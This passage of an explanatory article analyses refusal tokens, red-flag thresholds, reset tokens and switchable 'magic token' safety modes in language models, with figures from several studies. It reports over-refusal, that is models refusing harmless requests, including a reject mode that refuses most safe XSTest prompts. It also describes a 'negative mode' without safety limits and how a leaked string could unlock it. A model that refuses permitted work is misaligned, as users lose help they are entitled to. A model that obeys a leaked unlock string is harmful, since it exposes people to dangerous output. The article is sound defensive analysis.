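Switching off the single token removed 27 false refusals, but the model also stopped refusing 54 of the unsafe prompts. It still refused nearly two thirds of the unsafe prompts, so much of its refusal behaviour doesn't depend on the token. This helps protect against misconfigured software, but it also limits how far an operator can adjust the model. In a separate test on questions about recent events, no threshold brought false refusals below about 35%. Jain and colleagues attribute this floor to refusals the model learned from its ordinary conversation data.

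The 12.0% for category tokens probably understates over-refusal. A user who gets no help would consider the reply a refusal whatever the reason, but GPT-4, the judge in this test, counted some replies as answers even though they declined for a reason unrelated to safety. This may help explain why Alagharu and colleagues found a much higher rate on harmless XSTest prompts.

Switching off refusals in one category at a time worked well for four of the five categories. The model refused fewer requests in that category and treated the others much as before. The exception was humanizing requests, which often resemble requests in other categories. When a user asks for a stock recommendation, for example, the model might refuse because it has no current prices, because it can't see the user's portfolio, or because financial advice could be unsafe.

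Suppressing one token fails in such cases because the remaining tokens keep their relative odds. Suppose the humanizing token has a probability of 0.60, the unsupported token 0.25 and the respond token 0.15. If the software bans the humanizing token, the other two probabilities rise to 0.625 and 0.375, so the model still probably refuses, but for another reason. To get an answer, the operator would have to raise the respond token's probability or suppress several categories at once, and either change would affect other requests.

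### When the probabilities are accurate

An operator who wants to predict the effect of a threshold needs calibrated probabilities, which means that events with a predicted probability of 0.3 happen about 30% of the time. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between prediction and outcome. In its usual form, it sorts the $N$ predictions into bins and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\bar p_k - f_k\big|$$

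Here $n_k$ is the number of predictions in bin $k$, $\bar p_k$ is their average probability, and $f_k$ is how often the event happened. Jain and colleagues report three versions of this measure for the single refusal token, before and after raising the temperature to 2.

| What the measure compares | Original | Temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and actual appearance of the token | 0.12 | 0.11 |
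| Predicted and actual rate of refusals | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| The same rates, rescaled to the range the model can reach | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Before the correction, the predicted refusal rate was off by 27 percentage points on average. The third measure accounts for the model still refusing some requests and answering others at extreme thresholds. Much of the original error therefore seems to come from refusals that the token doesn't control and a temperature can't change.

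If only two tokens matter, a temperature of 2 replaces each token's odds with their square root. A probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91, and one of 0.02 becomes 0.125. All the probabilities move closer to one half, which corrects overconfidence but keeps the requests in the same order, so temperature scaling can't help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An operator who changes the temperature also has to choose the threshold again, because after scaling, a threshold of 0.1 catches every request with an original probability above about 0.012.

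All three measures compare the model's predictions with its own behaviour, but the cost formula requires the probability that the model *should* refuse. A model could predict its own refusals perfectly and still refuse the wrong requests, so an operator would need to check the token against requests labelled by people before applying the formula.

### The red flag thresholds

Xhonneux and colleagues monitored the red flag token's probability because they found this simpler than making the token more sensitive with a logit bias. They set the threshold at 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 and at 0.01 for Mistral. At probabilities this low, the token would rarely appear in the text without a bias. The operator would need a bias of about +6.9 to raise a probability of 0.001 to one half, or +4.6 for a probability of 0.01. A large bias would also put the flag into the answer, which monitoring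 avoids because it doesn't change the text.

Xhonneux and colleagues set a threshold for each model but don't explain how they chose the values. If they used results on the test prompts, the near-complete defense against prefilling and sampling would partly reflect that choice. An operator should choose the threshold on one set of prompts and measure errors on another.

The harmless test set is too small to show that false flags are rare. If a model flagged none of its 159 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 1.9%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would have 19,000 false flags. Only 40 of the prompts resemble harmful requests, and even if a model flagged none of them, its true rate on such prompts could be as high as 7.2%. An operator would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false flags to show with the same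 confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

The clearest evidence on the trade-off comes from the fine-tuning test, in which Xhonneux and colleagues varied the threshold and plotted the share of harmful prompts that the defense stopped against the share of harmless prompts it stopped. An operator can use this plot, known as an ROC curve, to choose between more protection and fewer false alarms. The rival method CAT has no token to adjust, so each trained version gives only one point on the plot. This is an advantage of control tokens, since an operator could respond to complaints about blocked answers in minutes by changing the threshold. But this curve is for a Llama model after an attack, and an intact model could have a different false alarm rate.

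### What resets cost

Zhang and colleagues measured the speed of their Llama model on the safety prompts, using a single H100 graphics processor. The reset model took on average one second longer to produce the first word of the text users would keep, and its useful output per second fell by about 12%. If half of the prompts led to a reset, as in the main safety test, each reset delayed the answer by about two seconds.

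They then applied biases of −5, −10, −15 and −20 to the reset token. At −5, the model recovered most of the lost speed and was about as safe as before. If the software takes the most likely token and the reset token has one main competitor, a bias of −5 allows a reset only when the reset token's original probability is above about 99.3%. So most of the resets that prevented harm seem to have had probabilities near 100%, while many of the needless ones had lower probabilities.

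With a bias of −20 on the reset token, the model gave about twice as many harmful answers. It did so on roughly 3% of the prompts, still less than the 5.2% for the model trained without a reset token. Some resets may still have happened despite the bias, or the training may have made the model safer in other ways. Zhang and colleagues report that positive biases did not improve safety, because the token was already so likely.

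On everyday prompts from OpenAssistant, the reset token had almost no effect on output per second and caused only a small delay, which a negative bias reduced. A bias of −5 looks like a sensible default for ordinary use, but the published attack results don't include a bias. Because a bias that suppresses uncertain resets might also make the model easier to attack, an operator should repeat the attack tests before adopting it.

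The one-second delay is also a minimum, because it measures the time until the first word that isn't deleted. If an operator holds back each answer until it is complete, to hide deleted text, users wait longer even when the model never resets.

### Safety modes that the operator selects

An operator can insert a marker that sets the model's behavior, instead of applying a threshold or bias to a token that the model predicts. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to switch among three modes. The positive mode gives safe and constructive answers, the reject mode refuses, and the negative mode answers without safety limits so that the operator's own staff can test for weaknesses.

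The marker, called a magic token, is a random string of eight letters and digits. It would normally take up several vocabulary entries, so it isn't a control token in the strict sense. The operator's server puts it in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message.

For each of about 11,000 English prompts, Qwen3-8B wrote one answer in each mode. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then taught the model to match the answer $y^m$ to the mode $m$:

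$$L = -\sum \log p_\theta(y^m \mid x, m)$$

The operator supplies the marker, so this loss doesn't train the model to choose it, whereas the refusal-token loss does. Si and colleagues suggest that a separate moderation system could select the reject mode for risky requests. False alarms would then depend on both the moderation system and the language model.

| Mode and test | Safe and constructive | Refusal | Harmful |
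|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, average of five English test sets | 95.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Positive, XSTest | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Reject, average | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0% |
| Reject, XSTest | 16% | 84% | 0% |
| Negative, average | 31.8% | 0.4% | 67.8% |
| Negative, XSTest | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In reject mode, the model refuses many safe prompts. It refused 84% of the 450 prompts in XSTest, or about 378. Only 200 of the 450 are unsafe, so it must have refused at least about 178 of the 250 safe ones, or roughly 70%. If the moderation system wrongly selected this mode for 5% of such safe prompts, and the model refused those at the same rate, it would refuse at least 3.5% of all such prompts.

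In the positive mode, the model refused only about 1% of all the XSTest prompts, so it refused at most about 3% of the safe ones. This is lower than the 12% to 16% for refusal tokens, but the judges used different definitions. In a published example of a positive answer, the model responds to a request for an untraceable weapon by explaining that making one is illegal, which many people would call a refusal. The judge, a classifier that Si and colleagues developed, agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of 2,540 samples. It therefore applies these labels accurately, but the 1% still isn't comparable with other studies' refusal rates.

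The negative mode is less selective than Si and colleagues suggest. They describe it as avoiding indiscriminate harm and report that it gave harmful answers to 71% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. But half of all 450 answers were harmful, so about 83 of the safe prompts, or a third, also received harmful answers. Selecting this mode by mistake for ordinary users could therefore harm people who had asked for nothing dangerous.

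Si and colleagues tested the model with and without the correct positive string, using a score that gives full credit for a constructive answer, half for a refusal and none for a harmful answer. A model that refused everything would score 50 out of 100. With the correct string, the model averaged 97.5 on the English tests. It remained fairly safe without it, scoring 94.0 with no system prompt and 90.8 with random strings, compared with 78.3 for the original Qwen3-8B.

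The greater danger is that the negative string leaks. An attacker who learned it and could put it in the system prompt would have a model trained to answer harmful requests. A privileged token stays protected even when everyone knows what it is. Operators shouldn't rely on secrecy alone to protect magic strings, and could also filter them out of user input.

### Who should hold the setting

Jain and colleagues suggest that individual users could adjust refusal rates, but think users of a hosted model shouldn't have access to the respond token. Both positions make sense if the operator's software sits between the user and the model and offers only a limited range of settings. A user might prefer a guess to a request for missing details, and a bad guess would mostly affect that user, so users could reasonably control the incomplete and indeterminate categories. A wrong answer in the safety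 category can hurt somebody else, which is a good reason for the operator to control that threshold.

Because the categories overlap, a vague but dangerous request might mainly trigger the incomplete token, and a user who had switched that category off could then get an answer. The software could prevent some of these cases by checking the safety token's probability before applying the user's settings.

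Xhonneux and colleagues warn that tools for filtering harmful content can also be used for censorship and can reinforce the operator's biases, even unintentionally. Si and colleagues trained one model with two policy markers, one for US-centred norms and one for Chinese regulations. It scored 97.5 in English and 95.1 in Chinese, about the same as models trained on one policy each. One server can therefore apply different rules to different users, who normally can't see which rules apply to them. Operators could reduce this problem by publishing the policy in force and how often it blocks harmless requests.

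The negative mode is an easier decision because no ordinary user needs it. Si and colleagues put all three modes in one model partly to save the cost of running several. Moving the negative mode to a separate model for internal testing would give up some of that saving, but it would prevent a leaked string or a configuration error from turning the mode on in the public service.
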